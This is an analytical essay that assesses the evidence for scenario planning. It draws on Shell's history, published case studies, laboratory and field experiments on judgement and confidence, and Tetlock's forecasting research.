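The clearest link between a scenario and a large investment involves an investment that failed. Shell invested in Gulf General Atomic's design for a high-temperature gas-cooled nuclear reactor, but eventually concluded that nobody could build it profitably at realistic prices. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning who had brought Wack to London, recalled that the work of Newland and his close colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear energy. Turnbull adds that Newland's earlier study of the year 2000 had encouraged Shell to move into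 both.

One loss does not prove that the decision was bad, since a half share in a reactor company could have been a sensible hedge for an oil company that expected to lose its oil fields. But some people at Shell already saw in 1971 that nuclear plants took a long time to build and raised safety problems. And the reactor stayed unprofitable even when the oil price rose higher than the planners had imagined. Shell's planners had foreseen trouble in oil but still drew an expensive conclusion about what to buy instead. Kleiner mentions other extremely costly investments of the 1970s and 1980s that the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid.

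Jefferson thinks the team had a major influence on refining and chemicals, mainly by curbing unfounded optimism. In about 1975, Shell was considering a major expansion in chemicals because sales were recovering. Jefferson persuaded the chemicals planners that customers were only restocking. In 1981, senior managers in refining wanted their planners to supply a rationale for expansion, and he successfully argued against it. These benefits are believable, and they would hardly show in a company's accounts, which don't record avoided losses. But Jefferson is describing arguments he won himself, and an economist with good data on oil demand might have won them without a scenario.

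Wack reported that Shell, already less centralised than the other large oil companies, decentralised further. In *Strategic Planning in a Turbulent Environment* (2003), the management scholar Robert Grant studied planning at eight of the world's largest oil companies and found that they had generally shifted responsibility for strategy from head-office planners to business managers since the end of the 1970s. Shell may have moved first, but companies that did not share its attachment to scenarios also decentralised, which gives some reason for caution about crediting scenarios with the change. Grant also thought the companies' planning systems helped them to adapt but showed limited innovation and analytical sophistication.

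There is less evidence on oil stocks and tankers. The editors who praised the 1981 sale did not say how much oil Shell sold, who made the decision or which scenario Shell used. Shell's planners did issue a "Hard Times" scenario in March 1981, so a connection to the sale is plausible. Wack wrote that many executives were reluctant to slow tanker construction, but *Uncharted Waters Ahead* does not report that Shell cancelled or delayed any tankers.

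### The "Ugly Sister"

People often say that scenarios lifted Shell from the bottom of the oil industry to the top. In Kleiner's version, Forbes called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the seven big oil companies because its finances were relatively weak in the late 1960s. He says Shell then became one of two breakout leaders, with Exxon, but he gives no figures and does not say whether he means sales, profits or market value.

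The claim is wrong if it is about size, because Shell was already the world's second-largest oil company in the 1960s, behind the company that became Exxon. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell's share of the world's oil and gas fell from 10% before the crises of the 1970s to less than 2% by 2013. Other Western companies' shares also fell when governments took over their oil fields.

Shell may well have risen in profitability. To credit scenarios with that rise, someone would need to compare the seven companies' returns year by year and allow for their other differences. For example, Shell had long bought much of its Middle Eastern crude from Gulf, so it had fewer concessions of its own to lose than some rivals. Kleiner offers only a nickname and a general impression, which are not enough to show that planning caused the rise.

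### Insiders who disagree

Shell's record on the later shocks is also disputed. Kleiner says that scenario planning alerted Shell's managing directors to the oil price rise of 1979 and the collapse of 1986. He describes Newland reciting "Humpty Dumpty" to them in 1982 to warn that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, would break apart.

Jefferson disputes much of this. He calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" and says they took too little notice of instability in the Middle East and prepared too late for the fall in prices. In October 1974 both took seriously a scenario, "A New Belle Epoque", that most of their colleagues found too cheerful. In March 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that opposition to the Shah of Iran would eventually overthrow him, but only one other member of the scenario team agreed. The June 1978 book did mention a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran, as a political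 "accident".

Jefferson's memories should be held to the same standard as Wack's. Jefferson also says that he privately guessed an oil price of $10 to $12 before the crisis, but he published both this and the hunch about Iran decades later. The colleague who had agreed with him about the Shah hinted at trouble in a journal article, but it appeared in April 1979, after the Shah had left. Jefferson's account is more useful when he quotes the scenario books than when he reports what he was thinking. He still values the method, calling Shell's ability to draw on alternative futures a "huge advantage", and his main complaint is that Wack got the credit for work that others did.

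Wilkinson and Kupers, also former Shell employees, write that the company nearly shut down its scenario work at least three times. They say that in the 1980s top management largely ignored its scenarios of economic growth and shifting power. Some veterans blamed the planners for not listening to executives' concerns, while others thought the scenarios dealt too little with energy and Shell itself. If so, even accurate scenarios could have had little effect on the company.

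### What the historians found

Historians have been less impressed than management writers. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) describes considerable hyperbole about the scenarios after Wack's articles came out. She notes that the economic historians who wrote Shell's official history were paid by the company and played down the criticisms they included. Shell (2013) called its fortieth-anniversary book a "celebration of scenario planning". In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) argues that the method gained legitimacy through the business of "thought leadership", as large companies came to rely on the charisma of its practitioners.

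Turnbull, who worked with Wack's papers and British government records, reports that Fosbrook doubts whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all. Turnbull agrees that self-promotion and good public relations made Wack's reputation, and names Kleiner as one of the people who promoted him. But he concludes from Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. He also traces their influence on Edward Heath's government, which heard Shell's warnings and its case for saving energy.

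Turnbull and Andersson both think Shell used scenarios to shape the future as well as to prepare for it. Turnbull argues that Shell wanted its customers to use less oil because that would weaken the threat of nationalisation. Andersson sees the scenarios as Shell's answer to two groups that treated oil as a limited resource, OPEC and the Club of Rome, which was behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). If they are right, an executive could have considered the scenarios a success because ministers listened, even if Shell's own investments did not change. Wack was disappointed by governments too, since he concluded before the embargo that they would react only afterwards.

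Turnbull also mentions that other oil companies warned governments of coming shortages. If several companies saw the crisis coming, foreseeing it cannot explain why Shell did better than the others. Shell's defenders would have to show that it made better use of the warning.

In *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, Vecchiato (2019) followed Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and found that its scenarios had missed some major developments.

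### Beta Co and the whisky bottler

Accounts of failed scenario projects are rare. In *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) describe one of their own, at a large corporation they call Beta Co. Before the exercise, they interviewed the nine members of its senior management team. One said the company would not exist in ten years if it went on as it was. But the managers also feared change. Another manager described the team as "talented amateurs" in the fields Beta Co might move into, and the company's latest experimental venture had been slow and discouraging.

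The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann had described how people behave when every option looks dangerous and they have given up hope of finding a better one. They put the decision off, pass it to someone else, or exaggerate the advantages of what they are already doing. Beta Co's managers did all three, saying that the main product had another ten or twenty years, that the board had to decide, and that customers disliked changing suppliers.

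In the scenario exercise, the managers concluded that new technologies would eventually replace their main product and treated this as predetermined. They devised several strategies, but none worked in all the scenarios, so the company could only carry on as before. Hodgkinson and Wright say that the exercise failed mainly because the managers defended themselves against the stress of the decision, and that the chief executive made this worse.

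This fits poorly with Wack's theory that a new mental model leads to new decisions. Beta Co's managers already saw the threat, and the scenarios made it clearer, but the managers had no promising alternative. Wack wanted scenarios to lead to new options, but a company in Beta Co's position may have none to discover.

In 2008 Wright and colleagues, including van der Heijden, reported a success in reply. They asked the same interview questions at CBC Co, a whisky bottler in Glasgow, and then ran three workshops for its managers. An outsider challenged the managers in the second. The managers had been proud of how flexibly they met urgent orders, but they came to see that they were carrying everyone else's risks, because they paid for large stocks of empty bottles, labels and caps and rearranged production whenever a customer ordered at short notice. They proposed that CBC Co should manage supply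 for the whole group. About eighteen months later, a director confirmed that it had taken on this role.

Wright and his colleagues attribute the different results to the managers' state of mind beforehand. Managers at CBC Co disagreed about whether the current strategy was risky, but nearly all believed they could improve it. Those at Beta Co saw serious risks in both keeping their strategy and changing it. The researchers therefore advise consultants to study the interviews before running the exercise, because frightening managers without giving them a way out may strengthen their resistance.

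The advice is sensible, but comparing two companies is a weak test of the explanation. Technology was about to make Beta Co's product obsolete, while demand for whisky was going to continue, and that alone could explain the different results. The researchers also knew how both exercises had turned out when they interpreted the interviews. They selected 84 of the 576 quotations from CBC Co and acknowledge that their reading was subjective. They defined success as managers willingly changing their strategy, and gave no profit figures. A stronger test would be to read interviews from twenty companies, predict which exercises would fail, and then run all twenty.

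O'Keefe and Wright, in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, report another failure, in which a chief executive kept to the same strategy despite strong pressure to change it. Kleiner admits to a failure of his own. During the dot-com boom he helped an internet service provider write four scenarios, three of them about easy success. In the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. The group would not take it seriously, and the company no longer exists. Kleiner wishes he had told his clients that Gruel was predetermined, but he wrote this after the crash, and a client could fairly have asked at the time how he knew.

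### Why the published cases mislead

Hodgkinson and Wright wrote about their failure partly because popular management books gave the impression that scenario techniques always work. They warned that readers who never hear of the failures may use the techniques in unsuitable situations.

Published case histories can make scenario workshops look effective even if the workshops make no difference. Suppose that 100 companies hold workshops and 30 of them prosper over the next five years, but the same 30 would have prospered anyway. Because success attracts clients, consultants write up ten of those 30 and only one of the other 70. The success rate in the published accounts is then 91%, compared with 30% among all the companies.

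Published company histories can make scenario planning look more successful than it is, even if everyone involved is honest. Consultants need their clients' permission to publish, and few companies want to publicize a bad year. Firms that fail altogether have no managers left to interview. Participants remember the scenario that came true and forget the others, and they are usually the only people with access to the documents. Wright and his colleagues sensibly advise consultants to turn away unreceptive clients, but doing so will raise the consultants' success rate without improving the method.

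Kleiner says that companies that use scenarios really well tend to avoid publicity because they fear others will copy them, and gives the South African energy company Sasol as an example. This is possible, but successes that nobody can inspect do not help a reader judge the method.

Shell's fame is a selection effect. Many organisations were writing about the future in the early 1970s, and a very large shock happened to hit the industry Shell's planners were studying. If the embargo had come in 1985, fewer people would have heard of Wack, although his reasoning about Iran and Saudi Arabia would have been no worse.

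Case histories are still useful for some questions. One good case can show that something is possible, and the January 1973 book shows that planners can describe the causes of a discontinuity before it happens. One failure can refute the claim that scenarios always help. Unlike a table of profits, cases can also show how a method works or where it stalls. The interviews at Beta Co are convincing on this point because Hodgkinson and Wright recorded them before the exercise, when nobody knew the outcome.

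But managers cannot learn from such stories how often scenario planning works, however many they read, because nobody knows how many projects went unreported. They also cannot learn what would have happened without the scenarios. CBC Co might have reorganised its supply chain after an ordinary strategy meeting with the same outsider in the room. To find out, researchers would have to give similar groups the same problem and have only some of them use scenarios.

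## Experiments on how scenarios change judgement

Few researchers have compared the judgement of people who use scenarios with that of people who don't. A doctoral thesis, *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry* (Gökmen, 2022), searched systematically for papers that set out to test whether scenario planning works, and found 21. Fourteen rely on workshop questionnaires, interviews, observation or surveys of firms. The other seven test people's judgement more directly, but six of these used students for at least part of the sample. The seventh, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), used transport experts.

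In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) explain why the participants in these experiments are so often students. A researcher who wanted to test scenario planning inside a company would have to assign some of its strategists to a scenario exercise at random and keep the rest from hearing about it. Many management researchers also distrust laboratory experiments, because they remove the complexity that scenarios are supposed to handle. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that medical researchers test each treatment separately even when they expect a combination to work best.

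### Are people less sure of themselves afterwards?

Schoemaker's claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence has been tested in the most experiments, starting with his own. According to Gökmen, 65 MBA students at the University of Chicago and 63 of their friends took part in the first experiment. Participants forecast quantities related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as profit margin or market share, and put a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after constructing several scenarios.

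This is what Wack's followers would expect, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that there was no control group. People who give a range twice may widen it the second time simply because they have thought about the question for longer. In Schoemaker's second experiment, with 75 students, extreme scenarios could narrow the ranges instead of widening them, perhaps because the students did not find those scenarios believable.

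His last experiment concerned whether people's beliefs about the future fit together. He asked 109 MBA students to read a case and estimate how closely its trends and uncertainties were correlated. Such estimates constrain one another. If a student thinks that the oil price and inflation have a correlation of 0.9, and that inflation and interest rates do too, then the correlation between the oil price and interest rates must be at least

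0.9 × 0.9 − (1 − 0.9²) = 0.62.

Scenario planning is meant to produce internally consistent scenarios, but most of the students gave sets of correlations that were mathematically impossible. Planners may widen the ranges people give, as Schoemaker hoped, while working from beliefs that contradict one another.

Two experiments with comparison groups produced less encouraging results. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol randomly assigned 82 business students to forecast sales either from a graph of past sales alone or from the graph and three scenarios (optimistic, pessimistic and in between). According to Gökmen, the students with scenarios were more confident, but they were no more accurate and no less surprised by the outcomes.

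Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 psychology students read one scenario, two scenarios or none before forecasting quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population for the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made students more confident in their forecasts. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one, although organisations often write several scenarios to avoid becoming too confident in one forecast.

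### Best cases and worst cases

Many managers use scenarios for more routine decisions than Wack had in mind, such as how much of a product to make next month. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this use with 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. The students saw graphs of 20 weeks of past demand for each of six phones and tablets. They forecast demand for the next week, estimated the probability that the true figure would be within 5% of their forecast, and divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the products. One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other.

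The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so they knew that the best forecast was always 125.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales (units) | Demand met, averaged across products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 | 665 | 44.9% |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 | 42.2% |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 | 42.6% |

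The scenarios therefore made the forecasts and production decisions worse. A standard forecasting program applied to the same graphs had an average error of 10.7 units.

The scenarios also did not reduce overconfidence. From each student's stated probability, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of demand (a measure of how much it varies) that the student was assuming. The true figure was 12.5 units for three of the products and 25 for the others, but the students' answers implied an average of about 5 or 6 units in both cases, with or without scenarios. All but six of the 408 answers implied too little variation, which supports Schoemaker's premise that people's ranges are usually too narrow.

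Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest figure and discounted the other. If demand had just fallen, the worst-case scenario seemed to explain why, and a random dip looked like the start of a decline. In their statistical model, when the latest figure was 20 units below the product's average, students without scenarios lowered their forecasts by about 21 units and students with scenarios lowered theirs by about 30. Yet both scenario groups rated the scenarios as useful for forecasting, at 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5. Evaluators of scenario workshops often rely on such ratings.

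This was a proper randomised experiment, but a formula produced the demand, so nothing in the stories could have helped anyone to forecast it. The students also read only a few sentences about a phone, whereas Shell's planners spent months finding out why the oil producers might hold back supply. The results are therefore better evidence about adding a best and a worst case to a sales forecast, which many firms do, than about scenario planning as Wack practised it.

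Related experiments suggest that adding an opposite view can make people more confident. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who had seen a second, opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts from the original one, and were more confident in them. Someone who reads about a boom after reading about a slump apparently finds the boom bigger by comparison. Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which people predicted the results of sports games or other people's preferences. Having to say how likely every possible outcome was usually made people more overconfident, not less as the researchers had expected, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed. These people were not planning anything, but the results cast doubt on the simple idea that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident.

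### Optimism and framing

People can also judge the same facts differently when they are presented as a story. In Sedor's 2002 experiments, which Gökmen summarises, 86 financial analysts forecast a company's earnings from information arranged either as a scenario or as a list. The scenario tended to make their forecasts more optimistic. The evidence was weak for the first year's earnings (p = 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 9% of the time) and stronger for the second year's (p = 0.02). A follow-up with 49 MBA students indicated that the arrangement of the information, not its content, had caused the difference. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that causal links make a story more convincing.

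A scenario planner could reply that Sedor's analysts read one story, whereas planners write several. But how people write them also matters. Min and Arkes (2012) asked 185 people who were engaged to be married to write plans and make predictions, then surveyed them again. Those who wrote a difficult plan in five steps made more realistic predictions than those who wrote an easy plan in two.

In a second experiment, with 127 business students, Min and Arkes also varied whether the story was optimistic or pessimistic. Students who wrote a difficult optimistic story were less over-optimistic than those who wrote an easy one. With pessimistic stories, the easy version made students more realistic. People probably treat the effort of imagining an outcome as a sign of how likely it is, so struggling to write eight steps to success makes them doubt they will succeed, while struggling to write eight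 steps to failure stops them worrying about it. A third experiment, with 148 students, supported this explanation, because the effect of a difficult optimistic story depended on whether the students took ease to be a good sign.

The response rate for the later survey ranged from 57% in the first experiment to 80% in the third. In the first, people whose plans had gone badly may have been less willing to reply. Still, the experiments suggest that, as a simple precaution, planners could insist on detailed steps for the future that everybody wants and accept a short, vivid account of the one they fear.

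The most favourable laboratory result concerns framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are described differently. A manager might approve a project when told it has an 80% chance of success but reject it when told it has a 20% chance of failure. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or a control group. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did.

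However, the participants rated the quality of their own decisions, and people may well think better of a result after a longer exercise. Goodwin and colleagues' students also liked the scenarios that were misleading them. The result on framing bias doesn't have this weakness, but Gökmen notes that traditional tools also reduced bias, including SWOT analysis, in which managers list a firm's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any structured exercise. Derbyshire and colleagues add that neither the students nor the simplified task represented managers dealing with a real strategic problem, although Meissner and Wulf claimed that their results would apply more widely.

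### Transport experts and thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues avoided this objection by studying people who were advising on a real decision. American transport agencies had to decide which roads, railways, ports and other facilities to invest in for the next 30 years. The agencies invited company executives, government planners, consultants and academics to three workshops and told them that their answers would inform the agencies' plans.

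The scenarios in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) took far more work than those in the student experiments. The researchers built four scenarios from a symposium, a brainstorming session, twelve short trial scenarios and a survey of people in the freight business. Each of the four had a 12-page brochure and a five-minute video of a fictional newscast from 2 November 2037.

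1. A few days before the workshop, each expert said which investments the agency should make and how confident they were in each answer.
2. The researchers assigned the experts to scenarios at random, within each type of organisation, so that every scenario had a similar mix of people.
3. In the morning, each group discussed its own scenario. The experts divided 100 points among the investments with poker chips and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. Then they answered the original questions again.
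4. In the afternoon, everyone watched all the videos and the groups explained their votes. Together they looked for investments that were useful in most of the scenarios and wasteful in none.
5. The experts then answered the questions a third time.

At the first workshop, held at the Washington State Department of Transportation, the researchers collected 343 pairs of answers, each from one expert judging one investment before and after using several scenarios. The experts changed their recommendation, their confidence or both in 55% of the pairs. At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, they did so in 70% of 285 pairs.

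But they were no less confident overall. At the port, their average confidence was 0.811 before and 0.814 after. In Washington State, they gave the highest level of confidence 158 times before and 157 times after. Many individual answers changed, however, with 51 falling from the highest level and 50 rising to it. For example, five experts became less sure about investing in cargo airports in the west of the state or turned against it, while six moved to the highest confidence in investing in the waterways along the Columbia and Snake rivers.

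There was no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's opinion. This makes the 55% and 70% hard to interpret. An expert who answers the same 15 questions twice in a week, with seven levels of confidence to choose from, will change many answers even if nothing happens in between. Such random changes would also tend to cancel out and leave the average where it was.

The direction of the changes is more informative. At the port, the researchers compared each expert's answers before and after the morning session. Of the changed answers about investments that the group had judged useful in its scenario, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed answers. For investments judged wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Random changes wouldn't follow the content of the scenario like this. But each expert's vote counted towards the verdict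 of a group of 10 to 15, so some of this agreement is between an expert's vote and their own questionnaire. The experts had also just heard their colleagues' arguments, which might have persuaded them without any scenario.

Experts who started with the highest confidence changed only about 36% of their answers after one scenario, compared with about 70% for less confident experts in Washington State. Very confident people may resist scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that a limit of the questionnaire could explain the difference, because someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty cannot give a more favourable answer.

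### A preference for flexible investments

The third workshop, at the US Department of Transportation, tested whether scenarios lead people to prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing. The least flexible was to carry out specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure without naming projects. This gave 351 pairs of answers.

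| Option | Before scenarios | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
| 2 | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3 | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4 (most flexible) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

On average, experts stopped choosing the least flexible option for about two of the 13 types. This change is large enough to matter in practice and is the best experimental support for Wack's belief that scenarios lead to different decisions. The experts still chose the least flexible option half the time. The researchers suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was so poor that it needed specific projects immediately.

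The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Phadnis and colleagues reported that chance would produce the fall in option 1 less than once in a thousand times, but their test treats the 351 answers as if 351 different people had given them. An expert who likes flexible funding for ports probably likes it for border crossings too. Suppose that the answers from one expert have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. Then the 351 answers contain only as much information as

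351 ÷ (1 + 12 × 0.3) ≈ 76

independent ones. The fall would be about 1.9 times its standard error, the size of difference that chance typically produces, instead of 4.0 times. Researchers usually ask for about 2.

The test also treats the answers before and after the workshop as coming from different people, although the same experts gave both. That mistake usually makes a real change harder to detect, so the two errors have opposite effects. The preference for flexibility probably did increase, but the evidence comes from a single workshop with 27 experts.

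The experts may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The questionnaire said how flexible each option was, and they had just spent a day hearing that the future was uncertain. The researchers promised them anonymity, which would have reduced any pressure to please. But the experts would not have to answer for their recommendations later, and changing an answer on a form is easier than giving up a project one has promised to build.

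### Why the results on confidence conflict

| Experiment | People | Scenarios | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker, first experiment | MBA students and friends | Built their own | Fell (wider ranges) |
| Schnaars and Topol | Business students | Received three | Rose |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology students | Received one or two | Rose |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Received one, then saw all | Unchanged on average |
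| Goodwin and colleagues | Business students | Received two | Unchanged |

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish confidence (how strongly people believe their own forecast) from subjective uncertainty (how widely they think the true value could vary). For example, a manager might forecast an oil price of $70, with a range of $60 to $80. After reading about a war and a recession, the manager might widen the range to between $40 and $120, but also feel better informed and trust the forecast more. Schoemaker would count the wider range as a fall in confidence, although the manager would report a rise on a questionnaire. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, every kind of scenario raised students' confidence, while the number and type of scenarios affected their uncertainty.

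The tasks also differed. A student who has never thought about the murder rate in Chicago has little basis for a forecast, so any story about it will seem helpful. Schoemaker's participants chose issues they already knew something about, so a scenario was more likely to disturb an existing opinion. Phadnis and colleagues mention both this explanation and the lack of a control group in the earlier experiment.

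It also seems to matter who writes the scenarios. People who build a story of failure must find the reasons themselves, while people who receive one can dismiss it. Some participants in two of the experiments wholly or partly rejected the scenarios they received, so Gökmen concludes that building scenarios is better. Goodwin and colleagues cite research by Newby-Clark and others in which people predicting how long a task would take ignored pessimistic scenarios. Writing their own scenarios seemed to make the scenarios more plausible to them and to reduce overconfidence. This explanation fits the table, but the only experiment in it where people built their own scenarios was also the only one without a control group. A researcher could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to build scenarios, read someone else's or do neither, and asking everyone the same questions.

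Researchers also disagree about how scenarios could reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker had proposed that they work through the conjunction fallacy. Derbyshire and colleagues reported that they did not find this effect in their own experiment, and that the transport workshops had not reproduced Schoemaker's results either. After Schoemaker objected, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) agreed that he had not directly tested the mechanism in 1993, and said that no single experiment could refute it. The transport workshops are weak evidence about this mechanism because the experts said whether to make an investment and did not estimate how probable a story was.

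These averages don't measure whether people became better judges. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were too confident, and the average can stay the same even when judgement improves. The scenarios helped the experts in Washington State a great deal if the experts lowered their confidence where they were wrong and raised it where they were right, but not at all if the 51 falls and 50 rises were random.

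### Giving up a strategy that used to work

Wack worried more about managers who carry on as before when their business changes than about confidence. Derbyshire and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Audia and others gave two groups the same strategic task but different information about the company's past results. The group that saw good results was less inclined to change strategy, even though the company's environment had changed radically.

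*Overcoming strategic persistence* tests whether scenarios help people change strategy. Participants played several rounds of a strategy game in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Those who analysed several scenarios were more likely to do so. The scenarios worked indirectly, by strengthening players' belief in a new strategy, and their effect depended on the players' earlier performance.

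This result helps to explain the failure at Beta Co, whose managers had no alternative they believed in. But the game was designed so that players needed to change strategy, so a method that only made people restless would also have done well. That restlessness would harm a company whose strategy still worked. A second version of the game, in which the best choice was to keep the current strategy, would show whether scenarios improve players' judgement or only make them more willing to change.

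### Scenarios and language models

Some recent experiments use language models in place of people. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compares instructions given to a model before it makes a forecast. One instruction, to imagine different scenarios in which the event does or does not occur, was among nine that had positive effects. Another was called "Deep Breath", so the benefit may not come from the scenarios in particular. When researchers try many instructions, some will also appear to help by chance. Even if imagining both outcomes slightly improves a model's forecasts, that is weak evidence that scenarios would improve the judgement of a board of directors.

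Language models can also write the scenarios. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) uses a Delphi survey to examine whether these models, now several generations old, can generate scenarios like those that people write. Even if they can, the scenarios may still mislead readers, as the human-written ones did in Goodwin and colleagues' experiment. To learn whether model-written scenarios are useful, researchers would have to give them to people facing a decision and compare their choices with those of people given human-written scenarios or none.

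Models could greatly reduce the work such experiments take. The transport researchers needed a symposium, a survey and several rounds of drafting to produce four scenarios. With a model, a researcher could produce dozens of versions of a scenario that differ in one feature, such as length, vividness or whether the ending is happy, and test which features change people's judgement.

### Which claims the experiments reach

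Researchers can test calibration only when they know the right answers. Schnaars and Topol could compare sales forecasts with outcomes, and Goodwin and colleagues had generated the demand themselves. Scenarios did not make the forecasts more accurate in either experiment. Nobody can score the transport experts' judgements, because no later event will show whether an agency should have invested in a port. Forecasting tournaments, in which organisers have trained some participants to use scenarios, are better suited to testing calibration.

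The evidence is stronger for the claim that scenarios change decisions. The transport workshops and the strategy game both support it, although only the game had a comparison group. The evidence on flexibility is a change in what 27 experts said they preferred. No experiment has followed a plan for long enough to test whether companies that use scenarios can change course more cheaply.

Researchers have measured whether scenarios improve results only in artificial settings. Players of the strategy game did better with scenarios, while students running an imaginary factory did worse. None of these experiments tests whether scenarios help people notice change earlier. A researcher could test this by showing two groups the same news, having one of them write scenarios beforehand, and recording when each group first noticed that something had changed.

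The experiments also cover very short periods. Phadnis and colleagues collected their last answers within a week of each workshop, and they stress that they studied a single use of scenarios, whereas Shell's managers were given new ones every few years. Repeated use of scenarios might have a stronger effect than one workshop, or managers might get used to them and stop paying attention.

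## Predictions and published scenarios scored against events

For almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert rated how likely each one was. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that most of the experts had a doctorate and that they averaged twelve years of experience. They barely did better than a rule that gives each outcome one chance in three, and worse than simple extrapolation.

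Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ones. Foxes forecast better, and when events surprised them, they changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. A scenario consultant would therefore expect hedgehogs to benefit more than foxes from imagining alternatives.

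### Canada and Japan

Tetlock tried this with some of his experts, using the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. When he asked only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the outcomes into many smaller scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. The probabilities then added up to 1.58 on average, and 2.09 for the foxes.

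The economist Bryan Caplan, who described the exercises on Econlib in 2006, adds that the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the subject were the most prone to this, because they knew enough to make each story convincing, such as one in which Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta starts to look towards the United States. Hedgehogs were less prone to it because they dismissed the odder stories.

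Dividing every probability by 1.58 brings the total back to 1 but does not undo the damage. After the experts adjusted their figures, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. An invented example shows how this can happen. A fox starts with a 10% chance that Canada breaks up and a 90% chance that it holds together. The exercise describes eight ways to break up, and the fox gives each of them 8.5%, or 68% in total, while leaving the chance of unity at 90%. After the adjustment, the chance of a break-up is

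0.68 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 43%.

Canada held together, so the fox's Brier score gets worse, from 0.1² = 0.01 to 0.43² ≈ 0.18. If the exercise had described eight ways for Canada to hold together and one way to break up, the error would probably have gone in the other direction. Scenario planners mostly write about change, so their exercises are likely to make people expect too much of it.

Probabilities that add up to 1.58 are wrong whatever happens in Canada, but it is harder to say whether the experts were wrong to raise the chance of a break-up. In October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only 50.6% to 49.4%, so someone who had given secession a 20% chance may have judged the situation better than someone who had said 5%. The exercise also covered only two subjects, a small sample, and the same exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 might have favoured the foxes.

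### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament for five university teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments as part of its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years.

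The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Of these, 653 traded in prediction markets and 1,593 gave probabilities directly. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,593 to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also assigned each person to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to work in a team. This made nine groups of about 177 people. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could update their forecasts until a question closed. The first year's scores covered 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

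Each training module was given at the start of the year and took about 45 minutes. In scenario training, people learned to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. They also learned not to predict too much change, write incoherent scenarios or give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that scenario training covered driving forces and best and worst cases, which also appear in many scenario workshops. In probability training, people learned to look up how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence.

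People with scenario training forecast more accurately than people with no training (t = 3.25, meaning the difference was 3.25 times its standard error). People with probability training were more accurate than those with scenario training (t = 2.23). Scenario training still helped after the researchers allowed for how early people made their first forecast and how often they updated it.

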